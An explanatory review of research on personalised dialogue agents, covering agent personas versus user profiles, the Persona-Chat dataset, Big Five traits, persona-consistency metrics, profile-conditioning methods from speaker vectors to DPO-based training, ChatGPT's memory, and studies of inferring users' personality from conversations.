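# Personalised dialogue agents: persona profiles, Big Five traits and the measurement of persona consistency

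## What is a personalised dialogue agent, and what is a persona?

A dialogue agent is a program that holds conversations with people in ordinary language. A personalised dialogue agent also bases its replies on a profile, a store of information about one person or character. Most current agents run on large language models (LLMs), programs that continue a text piece by piece. Developers usually give an LLM a profile by including it in the text the model receives before the conversation begins.

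Researchers mostly call such a profile a persona. *Recent Trends in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (Chen, Nishida and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 22 datasets and 17 systems, uses the word for the background, interests or behaviour that shape an individual's identity. The persona may belong to the agent or the user, and researchers cause a good deal of confusion by not saying which.

### Whose persona?

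The stored fact "I am a vegetarian" calls for different replies depending on whether it describes the agent or the user. If it describes the agent, the agent could say it made a lentil curry when a user asks what it had for dinner. When a vegetarian user asks what to cook tonight, the agent could suggest a recipe without meat.

*Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses "role-playing" when the persona belongs to the model and "personalisation" when it belongs to the user. However, *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018), the source of the field's best-known dataset, mostly uses "personalizing" to mean giving the agent a character of its own. The terms "agent persona" and "user profile" are clearer. An agent persona consists of facts or traits that the system has to present as its own, and a user profile consists of facts, preferences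 or traits that the system holds about the person it talks to. One product may need both. *AI YOU Town* (2026), which concerns digital twins of real people, combines continuous modelling of the user with a long-term memory that keeps the agent's character stable.

*Partner Matters!* (2021) pointed out that for years research had focused mostly on the agent's persona rather than its partner's. Early results gave researchers little reason to change this. Zhang and colleagues had a model choose among 20 candidate replies, one of which a person had really given at that point in the conversation. The model picked that reply 31.8% of the time without any profile, 50.9% with the profile of the speaker who was about to reply, and 29.9% with the profile of that speaker's partner. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to people's habit of talking about themselves, and thought that different instructions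 to the speakers would have changed the result. The low figure for partner profiles therefore probably reflects how they collected the conversations, and is only weak evidence that knowing one's partner is useless.

### What a profile contains

Chen and colleagues found that most datasets store a persona as short descriptive sentences, such as "I recently got a cat". Others use key-value attributes. For example, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized Dialogue Generation with Diversified Traits*, list one speaker as age 24, gender male, location Guangdong. Some datasets contain only a user ID linked to the user's past messages. A profile can also contain trait scores from a personality test. For *RealPersonaChat*, Yamashita, Inoue and colleagues (2023) asked 233 Japanese speakers to each write ten sentences about themselves and complete a 60-question personality test and several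 other questionnaires.

An annotator or the user usually writes persona sentences and form fields, but a system has to infer most of what past messages reveal. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a speaker answers a remark about clothes by calling herself a tomboy, and a reader can infer her gender although nobody asked about it. Trait scores can come from a questionnaire or from a model's estimate based on the person's writing.

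Recent systems often mix the two sources. In *PRISM-X* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o condenses a user's demographic data, self-written preferences and past conversations into a prose portrait, under instructions to keep facts apart from inferences. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalisation affects users over time, instead gave the model conversation summaries or questionnaire answers and told it not to speculate further about the person. Inference is tempting because the preferences users state outright are informative but sparse, as *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) observes, while behaviour is plentiful. But when *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested models on long, noisy chat histories built around more than 1,000 user personas, even the strongest struggled to track what the users preferred. If an inferred profile is wrong, a reply can still match it perfectly, and a score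 that only compares the two cannot detect the error.

### Persona-Chat

Much of the research on agent personas relies on a single dataset, Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations in which every speaker has a written profile. Zhang and colleagues proposed it to address three problems they saw in existing chatbots. Before 2018, developers often trained chatbots on film subtitles or tweets, and the chatbots had no stable personality because this text came from many different speakers. They also lacked long-term memory and tended to produce empty replies such as "I don't know".

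Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, first invented 1,155 characters, each described in at least five sentences of no more than 15 words. Other workers then rewrote the profiles in different words, so that "I just got my nails done" became a remark about regular pampering. The rewriting prevents models from succeeding just by matching words between profile and reply. The model that had picked the right reply 50.9% of the time with the original profiles did so 35.4% of the time with the rewritten ones, not far above its 31.8% with no profile.

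The researchers then paired workers at random, gave each a profile in its original wording, and asked the two to chat naturally and get to know each other. Neither could see the other's profile. In an early trial the workers talked about themselves too much, so the researchers told them to ask questions as well as answer them. The software also rejected messages that copied profile lines. The researchers collected 10,907 dialogues of about 15 messages each. In one sample conversation, a speaker whose profile mentions four children and a love of *Game of Thrones* is asked how things are going, and answers that the whole family is about to watch the show.

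Zhang and colleagues also had workers chat with the trained models and choose the right profile from two options. The workers chose correctly 81% of the time for the best model with a persona and 59% of the time for the same kind of model without one. They did not find the model with the persona more engaging. It averaged 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for the model without one, a gap well within the spread of the ratings.

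Persona-Chat became the standard test largely through the ConvAI2 competition. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, wrote that research on casual conversation had no established benchmark, and they aimed to provide one. The organisers gave the 23 entrants training data, evaluation code and baseline models, and scored their systems on a hidden set of new conversations. About half of the systems that Chen and colleagues surveyed used Persona-Chat or its ConvAI2 version. Shin, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation*, still use it, although they give their models the persona in the prompt.

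Its weaknesses follow from how it was made. The speakers are playing invented characters who are always meeting for the first time, so Dinan and colleagues called the exercise "only a meet-and-greet task". A model could imitate the exchange about *Game of Thrones* without any further knowledge of the show. *Improving Personality Consistency in Conversation by Persona Extending* (2022) notes that speakers also volunteer persona facts nobody has asked for, because the instructions push them to swap information.

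In RealPersonaChat, Yamashita and colleagues had speakers use their own personas, with no instructions about mentioning them. Words from the speaker's persona made up 2–3% of the words in an utterance, against 13–14% in the Japanese version of Persona-Chat. These figures are corrected for profile length, because the real profiles were nearly three times as long as the invented ones. Without the correction, the RealPersonaChat figure would nearly triple but still be lower. Outside readers also rated the RealPersonaChat dialogues as somewhat more satisfying (4.29 against 4.03 out of 5), even though they found it harder to tell which profile belonged to which speaker. If the English Persona-Chat resembles the Japanese version, the human replies that models learn to imitate mention the persona far more often than people do when they haven't been assigned one.

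### The Big Five

Facts about cats and jobs are one way to describe a person. Psychologists more often use personality traits, meaning characteristic patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour that persist over time and across situations. Diener and Lucas (2019), in *Personality Traits*, call the Five-Factor Model, or Big Five, the most widely used system of such traits. Its initials spell OCEAN:

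- Openness covers imagination and interest in new ideas. A typical questionnaire item is "have a vivid imagination".
- Conscientiousness covers industriousness and orderliness ("get chores done right away").
- Extraversion covers enthusiasm and assertiveness ("am the life of the party").
- Agreeableness covers compassion and politeness ("sympathize with others' feelings").
- Neuroticism covers volatility and withdrawal ("have frequent mood swings"). Some questionnaires score it in the opposite direction and call it emotional stability.

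The sample items come from OpenStax's *Big Five Scale description*, which presents a 20-item test. The paired aspects come from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection of questionnaire items.

People rate how well each item describes them, typically from 1 to 5. Some items describe the opposite of the trait, such as an extraversion item about being quiet. IPIP reverses the ratings for these items, so a 2 counts as a 4. The trait score is the sum of the ratings, which runs from 4 to 20 in the 20-item test, with its four items per trait. Longer questionnaires work the same way; University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* describes one with 44 items.

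Each Big Five score is a position on a scale, not a type. For types to exist, people would have to fall into groups with clearly different trait levels and little overlap, and decades of research have found no such groups, according to *On “New” Personality Types*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. The five scores are also mostly independent, so a very extraverted person may be high or low on neuroticism. Dialogue research sometimes reduces the scores to categories. Yamashita and colleagues, for example, label each speaker in their sample dialogue "high" or "low" on every trait, depending on which side of the median the score falls. Two people just either side of the median then get opposite labels, though their scores may differ by a single point.

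In this literature, "trait" can refer to demographic attributes as well as psychological ones. Zheng and colleagues use "personality traits" to refer to age, gender and location. They decided against using the Big Five in their system because they thought it was expressed too subtly in language and was too expensive to annotate.

### Words for measuring replies

Many automatic scores compare a generated reply with a reference reply, which a human gave at the same point in the dialogue. Precision is the share of words in the generated reply that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of words in the reference that also occur in the generated reply. If the model produces "I have a cat" and the human wrote "I have two cats and a dog", three of the model's four words occur in the reference, so precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/7. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision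 + recall), which is about 0.55 here. Persona F1 measures the overlap between the reply and the persona profile in the same way.

Word overlap is a crude measure. It can treat "cat" and "cats" as different words, and common words count as much as informative ones. Dinan and colleagues found that a program that always answered "i am you to do and your is like" would have scored an F1 of 19.6 out of 100 in their competition, slightly above the highest F1 of any entrant, 19.5.

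Natural language inference (NLI) is instead based on meaning: the task is to decide whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. "I have a dog" entails "I have a pet", contradicts "I have no pets", and is neutral towards "I like swimming". An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score another model's output, for example for relevance or accuracy. Tseng and colleagues report that its scores can track human judgments more closely than traditional metrics do.

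All of these tools can serve two purposes, which Chen and colleagues call consistency and coverage. Consistency is the degree to which replies do not contradict the profile or earlier replies. Coverage is how much of the profile shows up in the replies. Suppose an agent's persona includes being a vegetarian, liking swimming and having a father who used to work for Ford. A user asks about the weekend, and the agent replies that it rained, so it stayed in and slept. That reply is consistent with the persona but has zero coverage. If the agent had said that it went swimming and then ate a steak with its father, who used to work for Ford, coverage would have been high, but the steak would have contradicted the persona. The first reply is also a good answer to the question, but a coverage score does not reflect this because it ignores what the user asked.

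## How does a system make its replies depend on a profile?

Today's large language models can use a profile placed in their input. Earlier language models could not do this reliably, so from about 2016 to 2023 researchers built the profile into the model itself or trained special components to read it. Those designs are now mostly out of use, but choosing which facts suit a given reply is still a problem.

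### Speaker vectors

In 2016 the standard research chatbot was a sequence-to-sequence model. One neural network, the encoder, turns the user's message into a list of numbers called a vector, and a second, the decoder, produces the reply from that vector word by word. In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) trained such a model on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation and asked it where it lived. It replied Los Angeles. When they asked for the city, it replied Madrid, and when they asked for the country, England. It gave its age as 16 and then as 18. Because its training data came from many people, the model produced the most likely answer to each wording of the question.

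"A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model" (Li et al., 2016) gives each speaker a separate vector. The decoder receives this vector at every step, along with the previous word, so it can affect every word of the reply. When the model predicts a wrong word in one of the speaker's real replies, training adjusts the vector and the rest of the network to make the right word more likely. Speakers who write alike end up with similar vectors, so the model can guess details that a speaker has never mentioned. If two speakers both sound British but only one has mentioned living in the UK, the model becomes more likely to give the UK as the other's home too, which is a reasonable guess but may be wrong.

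A second version also took account of the listener. In the television series *Friends*, Ross talks differently to his sister Monica than to Rachel, his on-and-off girlfriend. Li and colleagues therefore combined the vectors of speaker i and listener j into one:

V(i,j) = tanh(W₁vᵢ + W₂vⱼ)

W₁ and W₂ are grids of learned weights, and tanh squeezes each resulting number to between −1 and 1. The decoder then uses V(i,j) in place of the speaker's own vector.

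The first version used data from 74,003 Twitter users who had each taken part in at least 60 exchanges. Speaker vectors lowered perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the words people wrote, from 47.2 to 42.2. BLEU, which measures how far a reply shares short word sequences with the human one, rose from 1.41% to 1.66%. Both BLEU scores are low, partly because a tweet can have many good replies and each output was compared with only one.

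A developer cannot write a fact such as "I am a vegetarian" into a speaker vector or check whether the vector already encodes it. A character with no past messages has no speaker vector.

### Attention over profile sentences

Zhang and colleagues, who created Persona-Chat, wanted profiles that people could read and edit. Their model turns each profile sentence into a vector pᵢ and compares it with a vector q for the conversation so far. It converts the similarities into positive weights that add up to one, an operation called softmax, and adds the weighted sentences to q:

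sᵢ = exp(sim(q, pᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(sim(q, pⱼ))

q⁺ = q + Σᵢ sᵢpᵢ

If a profile has three sentences with similarities of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of about 0.79 and the others just over 0.1 each. The model then ranks candidate replies by their similarity to q⁺, which the first sentence affects more than the other two do. This kind of weighting is called attention.

Attention added little when models chose among ready-made replies. A model with attention picked the human reply 50.9% of the time, compared with 49.1% for a simpler model that pooled the profile's words with those of the conversation. Attention mattered more for models that write their own replies. When Zhang and colleagues placed the profile in front of the conversation without attention, a sequence-to-sequence model got slightly worse. Its perplexity rose from 38.1 to 40.5, and it ranked the human reply first 8.4% of the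 time instead of 9.2%. With attention over the profile sentences, perplexity fell to 34.5 and the model ranked the human reply first 12.5% of the time. Today's prompts also place the profile in front of the conversation, but the networks of 2018 were probably too weak to find the useful sentence in a longer input.

### Choosing among sentences that fit

Attention compares the profile with what the partner has just said, and several sentences may fit equally well. Lian, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Select Knowledge for Response Generation in Dialog Systems*, illustrate this with a conversation from Persona-Chat. One speaker has no favourite band but likes reading *Twilight*. The other speaker's profile includes these facts:

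- She loves the band Red Hot Chili Peppers.
- She has size six feet.
- She wants to be a journalist but sells washers at Sears.

The first and third facts are both relevant. The human reply used the third: the speaker loves to write and wants to be a journalist, but has settled for selling washers.

This ambiguity harms training. If the model selects the sentence about the band, it has to produce a reply about journalism from information about music. Because the selected sentence doesn't help produce the reply, training does little to teach the model to use what it selects.

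Their method, PostKS (posterior knowledge selection), exploits the fact that the true reply is known during training. It calculates two sets of probabilities over the profile sentences. The prior uses only the partner's utterance, x, and the posterior uses both the utterance and the true reply, y:

prior: p(kᵢ | x) = exp(kᵢ · x) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ · x)

posterior: p(kᵢ | x, y) = exp(kᵢ · MLP([x; y])) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ · MLP([x; y]))

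Here kᵢ is the vector for a profile sentence, the dot is the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way, and MLP is a small network that merges the utterance and reply into one vector. Because the posterior is computed using the reply, it can put most of its weight on the journalist sentence.

During training, the system draws a sentence from the posterior and passes it to the decoder, which learns to produce the true reply with its help. At the same time, a loss called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence pulls the prior towards the posterior:

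KL = Σᵢ p(kᵢ | x, y) × log [p(kᵢ | x, y) / p(kᵢ | x)]

Suppose the posterior gives the band, feet and journalist sentences probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, and the prior gives them 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. The loss is about 0.48. If training moves the prior to 0.15, 0.05 and 0.80, the loss falls to about 0.05. When people use the finished system, it has no true reply to consult, so it draws a sentence from the prior, which has been trained to predict the sort of sentence people tend to use after such an utterance.

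Lian and colleagues used two further devices to make this trainable. Drawing a single sentence is an all-or-nothing step, which would normally stop the decoder's errors from correcting the selection probabilities, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-Softmax. They also added a "bag-of-words" loss, which trains the model to predict the words of the true reply, in any order, from the selected sentence. The word "washers" is hard to predict from a sentence about a band, so this loss pushes the posterior towards the journalist sentence. For the first five passes through the data, they trained on this loss alone.

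Annotators rated the replies from 0 to 2. The better version of PostKS averaged 0.97, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier model that read the profile and 0.70 for a model without one. The researchers also reported the score now known as persona F1. When a partner said they liked all music and asked about the agent's taste, one earlier model selected the wrong profile sentence and replied that it did not like broccoli. PostKS answered that it loved rock music and asked about the partner's favourite band.

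Lian and colleagues then added their selection method to Lost in Conversation, a leading entrant in the ConvAI2 competition, and its rating rose from 1.26 to 1.33. If the two rounds of rating are comparable, the stronger underlying model raised the rating more than the selection method did.

PostKS always passes a profile sentence to the decoder, even if none is relevant, because the probabilities it assigns across the profile add up to one. One version has a gate that can weaken the sentence's influence, but the system still has to pick one. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe later systems that judge each profile sentence separately and can reject them all. Training these systems usually requires a dataset that marks which profile sentence each utterance draws on. Chen and colleagues also criticise some work for overlooking that not every reply should be personal.

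### Profiles learned from past messages

In *One Chatbot Per Person*, Ma, Dou and colleagues (2021) learn the profile from a person's past messages, because written profiles are expensive to collect and go out of date, and users may not bother to fill them in. Their system, DHAP, is meant to reply in that person's place, for example when the person is busy. They call the learned profile a user profile, but it works as an agent persona because the chatbot speaks as the user.

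DHAP first runs all of Tom's past replies through a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and condenses them into a single vector, the general profile. This vector sets the starting state of the network that reads a new message, so DHAP can interpret the same message differently for different people. A programmer who reads a post praising "the new MAC" would probably think of a laptop, while someone interested in fashion might think of a lipstick.

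The system also stores each message Tom has answered, together with his answer. When a new message arrives, the system compares it with the stored ones and averages Tom's answers, giving more weight to those he wrote to similar messages. This average serves as a second profile that changes with the topic. A cricket fan may be talkative about cricket and reserved about everything else, and a single fixed vector would mix the two styles.

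Finally, the decoder can either generate a word from the general vocabulary or copy one from Tom's past replies. It mixes the two options at every step:

p(word) = p(generate) × p(word | generate) + p(copy) × p(word | copy)

Ma and colleagues tested DHAP on data from about 300,000 users of the Chinese platform Weibo and 315,000 users of Reddit. In a sample of 100 Weibo cases, annotators judged that 56% of DHAP's replies reflected the person's history, compared with 47% for the best competing model and 84% for the people's real replies. Removing the general profile lowered the BLEU score for single words from 9.3 to 7.7, and removing the profile that changes with the topic lowered it to 8.5.

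### Putting the profile in the prompt

With a large language model, a developer can now make replies depend on a profile without speaker vectors, a separate selection network or a collection of conversations with profiles attached. The developer writes the profile in ordinary sentences, adds the conversation and asks for the next reply. To change the persona, the developer edits the text. Chen and colleagues note that such models can reflect personas and personality traits described in a prompt.

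Replies still depend on the profile largely through attention. A Transformer applies attention throughout the network to everything in its input, including the profile, so the model can draw on different profile sentences as it writes each word. The model has also learned from far more text than the earlier chatbots, and developers have trained it to follow instructions. *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, learned from 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and Meta's Llama 3.1 from 15 trillion.

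In their experiments on Persona-Chat, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with only a prompt and no training on persona dialogues, roughly matched three models built specially for persona dialogue. They used the C-Score, which adds one point for each profile sentence that a reply entails and subtracts one for each that it contradicts. GPT-3.5 scored 0.809, and the three special models scored between 0.576 and 0.696. GPT-2 with only a prompt scored 0.333. Human raters saw less difference between GPT-3.5 and the special models. On a scale from 1 to 3 for persona consistency, they gave GPT-3.5 1.99 and the special models between 1.88 and 2.04.

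Changing the prompt can still make a large difference. Adding two example dialogues raised GPT-3.5's C-Score to 0.884 but lowered that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 0.611 to 0.219.

### Training a model to match its persona

Li, Liu and colleagues developed the Persona-Aware Alignment Framework (PAL), which trains a language model directly to prefer replies that fit the persona, because they did not think prompting was enough.

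They blame generic replies on the usual training method, next-token prediction, in which a model sees part of a human reply and has to predict the next token. This teaches the model to write fluent, coherent sentences, but it treats the persona as just another part of the input. Suppose an attorney replies that she works too much to watch TV. Only a few of her words depend on her profile, so a model can predict most of the reply well without using it. The results support this explanation, since ordinary training on Persona-Chat lowered GPT-2's C-Score from 0.333 to 0.173, even though the training data consisted of people playing personas.

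PAL has two training stages. The first uses next-token prediction to train the model on two tasks: picking the profile sentence that best suits the conversation, or answering "No persona data needed", and writing a reply from the profile and the conversation.

The second stage makes persona alignment the target. There was no accepted measure of alignment to train on, so the researchers built pairs of replies. The preferred reply in each pair is the one a human wrote in the dataset. The rejected one comes from the model itself after the first stage, when it sees the conversation but not the profile. They then apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training a model on such pairs. For a reply r, a conversation C and a persona P, it compares the model in training, π_θ, with a frozen copy, π_ref:

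δ(r) = log [π_θ(r | C, P) / π_ref(r | C, P)]

loss = −log σ(β × [δ(human reply) − δ(generated reply)])

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, controls how strongly the difference counts. At the start the two models are identical, so both δ values are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training raises δ for the human reply until it is 10 higher than for the generated one, the loss falls to about 0.31. The loss is computed over whole replies, so the model can no longer get a low loss just by predicting the common words correctly.

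To reply, the finished system first selects a profile sentence, or none, and then writes its answer from a prompt that contains the full profile and highlights the selected sentence. Using the full profile without selection, or highlighting a random sentence, gave worse results.

The researchers tested PAL on Persona-Chat, with 65,719 training samples, and on a similar Chinese dataset from Baidu with 353,016. The second stage needed far less data: 6,500 samples in English and 14,000 in Chinese. On Persona-Chat, Llama 3.1 with PAL reached a C-Score of 0.909. Prompt tuning, which trains only a small set of added parameters, brought the same model to 0.642. They also removed parts of PAL to see how the C-Score changed:

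| Version of PAL | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complete | 0.811 | 0.909 |
| No first stage | 0.391 | 0.625 |
| First stage with reply writing only | 0.726 | 0.798 |
| First stage with sentence selection only | 0.154 | 0.576 |
| No second stage | 0.521 | 0.641 |
| Second stage with human replies only, no pairs | 0.476 | 0.442 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for the researchers' explanation. Further next-token training on the human replies did worse than skipping the second stage, so the gain comes from contrasting good replies with bad ones.

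The model may learn more than persona alignment from that contrast, because the preferred replies come from people and the rejected ones from a model, so the two also differ in style and length. PAL could be learning to write like a Persona-Chat participant, which would fit its higher BLEU scores. Those participants mention their personas much more than people normally do. The researchers also used the C-Score on validation data to decide when to stop training, which favours PAL on that measure.

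Human ratings improved less than the C-Score. For persona consistency, raters gave Llama with PAL 2.82 out of 3, compared with 2.69 after prompt tuning and 2.28 with only a prompt. They rated its coherence with the conversation 2.49, the same as the untrained model's. PAL's lead over commercial models also depended on the data. With the reworded Persona-Chat profiles, its C-Score on Llama dropped to 0.625, below GPT-3.5's 0.809. The commercial models all date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how PAL would compare with current ones.

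One of the paper's examples shows how PAL encourages a model to mention facts from its profile. The partner, a vet with a dog, says that she lives in Florida and that there are many doctors there. The agent's profile includes a job in healthcare and a dog named Pedro. Without PAL, GPT-2 replied only that it loved Florida. With PAL, it added, "By the way, I have a dog named pedro", which raised its C-Score from 0 to 1. Li, Liu and colleagues consider the dog a good fit for a conversation about vets and doctors. GPT-4o mini kept to healthcare in Florida and got full marks for coherence, but it invented an administrative job and scored lower on persona consistency.

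### Profiles that grow during use

Persona-Chat supplies a finished profile, but an assistant that serves the same person for years has to build its user profile gradually. The full conversation history soon becomes too long or cluttered to include in every prompt.

In *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, PersonalAgent, to update a user's profile after each message. It uses the previous profile and the new message, without rereading the whole conversation. Before answering a request, it checks the profile for relevant preferences. If it finds none, it asks the user.

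During PersonalAgent's training, a second language model checked whether each inferred preference was complete, informative, consistent and free of invented details. In a test where about 3,000 tokens of irrelevant dialogue interrupted the conversation, PersonalAgent inferred preferences correctly 78.8% of the time. The same base model without this training was right 61.9% of the time, or 68.4% when it could retrieve relevant passages from the history. Prompting removed most of the need for training to make replies depend on a profile, but training can still help a system build and search the profile.

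OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a company announcement from 2026, describes how such a memory developed in ChatGPT. In the first version, from April 2024, ChatGPT wrote individual "saved memories" during a conversation, mostly after strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". These notes missed whatever the user had not flagged, and they became outdated. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that picks out useful information from past chats without a request from the user. The 2026 version relies mainly on this process and updates facts as time passes. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July changes after the trip to say that the user went there in July 2026.

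ChatGPT can also draw on material outside this memory. OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT does not search the history for every reply, but looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve the answer. It may also use what it finds to word a web search, for instance by adding the user's location or diet to a search for restaurants. The help article does not specify how ChatGPT judges relevance or in what form the facts reach the model.

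In one of the company's examples, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash control with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the user to check compatibility. With memory, it uses stored details of the camera, the housing and both flash units to recommend a particular trigger.

A summary page shows users the main things ChatGPT remembers, and a list of sources may appear below a reply, although OpenAI warns that neither is complete. Users can correct a fact, delete it or select "Don't mention this again". This last option makes ChatGPT refer to the fact less but leaves the original chat or file in place. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it.

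OpenAI judges the memory by whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and keeps its facts current. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's results for 2025 and 2026, in which recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. Preferences can include an instruction not to bring up a certain person again. None of the three goals covers leaving out a correct, current fact that the user has not forbidden but that does not belong in the answer.

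## Can a system infer a user's Big Five traits, and does adapting to them help?

An assistant can store facts that users mention, but users rarely mention their level of a trait such as neuroticism, so a system that adapts to personality usually has to estimate it from ordinary messages. These estimates are weak when people talk freely, and somewhat better when people answer questions chosen to bring out their traits. Most of the evidence that adapting to traits helps comes from simulated users.

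### Estimates from interviews

Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested language models on interviews with 555 American adults. The interviewees talked about their day, a difficult experience and how they coped with it, and recent good and bad events. In the same session they filled in the BFI-10, a Big Five questionnaire with two statements per trait. The researchers kept the 518 people who completed the questionnaire. Full transcripts averaged about 3,000 words.

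They tested GPT-4.1 mini and two 70-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.3 and a DeepSeek model. One prompt told the model to act as a clinical psychologist and rate the speaker from 1 to 5 on each questionnaire statement, based only on what the speaker had expressed. Two other prompts asked directly for the five trait scores.

The researchers measured the correlation (r) between the models' scores and the questionnaire scores. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores line up perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. GPT-4.1 mini had the highest correlation for a whole trait, 0.25 for conscientiousness. No model got above 0.15 on any other trait, and Llama's correlations for extraversion and neuroticism were both −0.10. Among the single statements, the models did best on "tends to be lazy" (0.27), perhaps because people sometimes say outright that they put off work.

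A correlation of 0.25 is of little use for judging an individual. If the scores follow a bell curve, a system that used them to decide whether each user was above or below the median would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The researchers also sorted the scores into low, moderate and high bands. The models' ratings were usually within one band of the questionnaire result in more than 70% of cases, but this is a weak test, because a program that always answered "moderate" would pass it every time. The models placed nearly 300 more people in the high band for agreeableness and conscientiousness than the questionnaire did.

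Using more of the interview text helped up to a point. With only the first 100 words, most correlations were below 0.06. With the first 1,000 words, they rose to about 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness, and the full transcript did not improve on that. Zhu and colleagues also report that asking the model to reason step by step made little difference, but both prompts they compared contain step-by-step instructions, so the comparison can't show whether such reasoning helps.

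The design may have lowered the correlations. Two statements per trait measure it imprecisely, and interviews about hardship may contain little evidence of how sociable someone is. All three models had slightly negative correlations for "is outgoing, sociable", although other studies have found extraversion to be one of the easier traits to infer.

### Estimates from guided conversations

In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot ask about personality indirectly. Their 33 participants each had 20 short conversations with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, four for each trait. For conscientiousness, the chatbot asked about something important the person had to get done that week, and for agreeableness, it asked about the last time someone had wanted a favour. It could follow up on vague answers, but each conversation was limited to ten user messages. A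 second language model then read all 20 transcripts and scored the five traits. Afterwards the participants completed the IPIP-50, a standard questionnaire with ten items per trait.

The correlations between the two methods were clearly higher than in the interview study:

| Trait | Correlation with the IPIP-50 |
|---|---:|
| Openness | 0.46 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 |
| Extraversion | 0.58 |
| Agreeableness | 0.38 |
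| Neuroticism | 0.44 |

With 33 people, these figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for extraversion runs from about 0.30 to 0.77, and the one for agreeableness from about 0.04 to 0.64. The participants were also mostly young, educated and comfortable with technology.

Matšenas and colleagues think the follow-up questions may explain why they did better than earlier work, such as a study in which GPT models read Facebook posts and reached 0.29 to 0.33. The choice of questions probably matters too, since asking whether someone would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day is close to a questionnaire item on extraversion. An assistant that helps people with spreadsheets and recipes rarely gets such direct evidence, so the interview study is probably the better guide to what such an assistant could infer.

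### Why stable or accepted scores can be wrong

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini three times on interviews with 50 people and compared the trait scores using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the runs agree perfectly. It ranged from 0.81 for agreeableness to 1.00 for conscientiousness. This shows only that the model scores the same text consistently, which doesn't make the scores valid. A program that judged conscientiousness by counting the words in the transcript would also give the same scores every time, without measuring conscientiousness.

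Users' approval is also a weak test of accuracy. Participants in the guided conversations rated both their chatbot and questionnaire scores about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, with no significant difference for any trait. Yet the two methods produced significantly different scores for agreeableness and extraversion. If people accept both sets of scores even where the scores differ, their approval cannot show which set is right.

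For the other three traits, Matšenas and colleagues call the methods statistically equivalent because their average scores did not differ significantly. But averages can match even when the scores for individuals are far off. If one method gives Anna 30 and Ben 70, and the other gives Anna 70 and Ben 30, both average 50. A small study can also miss a real difference between averages.

Matšenas and colleagues nevertheless suggest using conversational assessment in hiring and dating. The correlation for conscientiousness was 0.42, so an employer relying on the assessment would put more than a third of applicants on the wrong side of the median, even if the questionnaire measured the trait perfectly. That seems far too inaccurate for deciding who gets a job.

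### PersonaVLM's running average

An assistant can collect evidence over many conversations, which might make up for weak evidence in any single one. *PersonaVLM* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a 7-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. The system stores a score from 1 to 5 for each Big Five trait, alongside memories of facts, events and habits.

After each reply, the model estimates the five traits from the user's latest message and its context. The system then combines each new score with the stored one:

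p_new = λ × p_old + (1 − λ) × p_turn

Here p_old is the stored score, p_turn is the score from the latest message, and λ sets how much weight the stored score keeps. At turn m, its value is:

λ = 0.7 − 0.2 × cos(π × min(m, 50) / 50)

λ therefore starts at 0.5, reaches 0.7 at turn 25 and stays at 0.9 from turn 50 onwards. Suppose the stored extraversion score is 3 and a new message scores 5. At λ = 0.5, the stored score rises to 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.0. At λ = 0.9, it rises only to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2. The profile changes quickly while the system knows little about the user, and more slowly later on.

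The system then turns the scores into a short description and puts it in the prompt for the next reply. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether to hold a big birthday party or a small dinner. If the user's extraversion score is low, the assistant suggests that a small gathering would suit someone who prefers calm. If the score is high, it recommends the party and adds "hello, high extraversion!"

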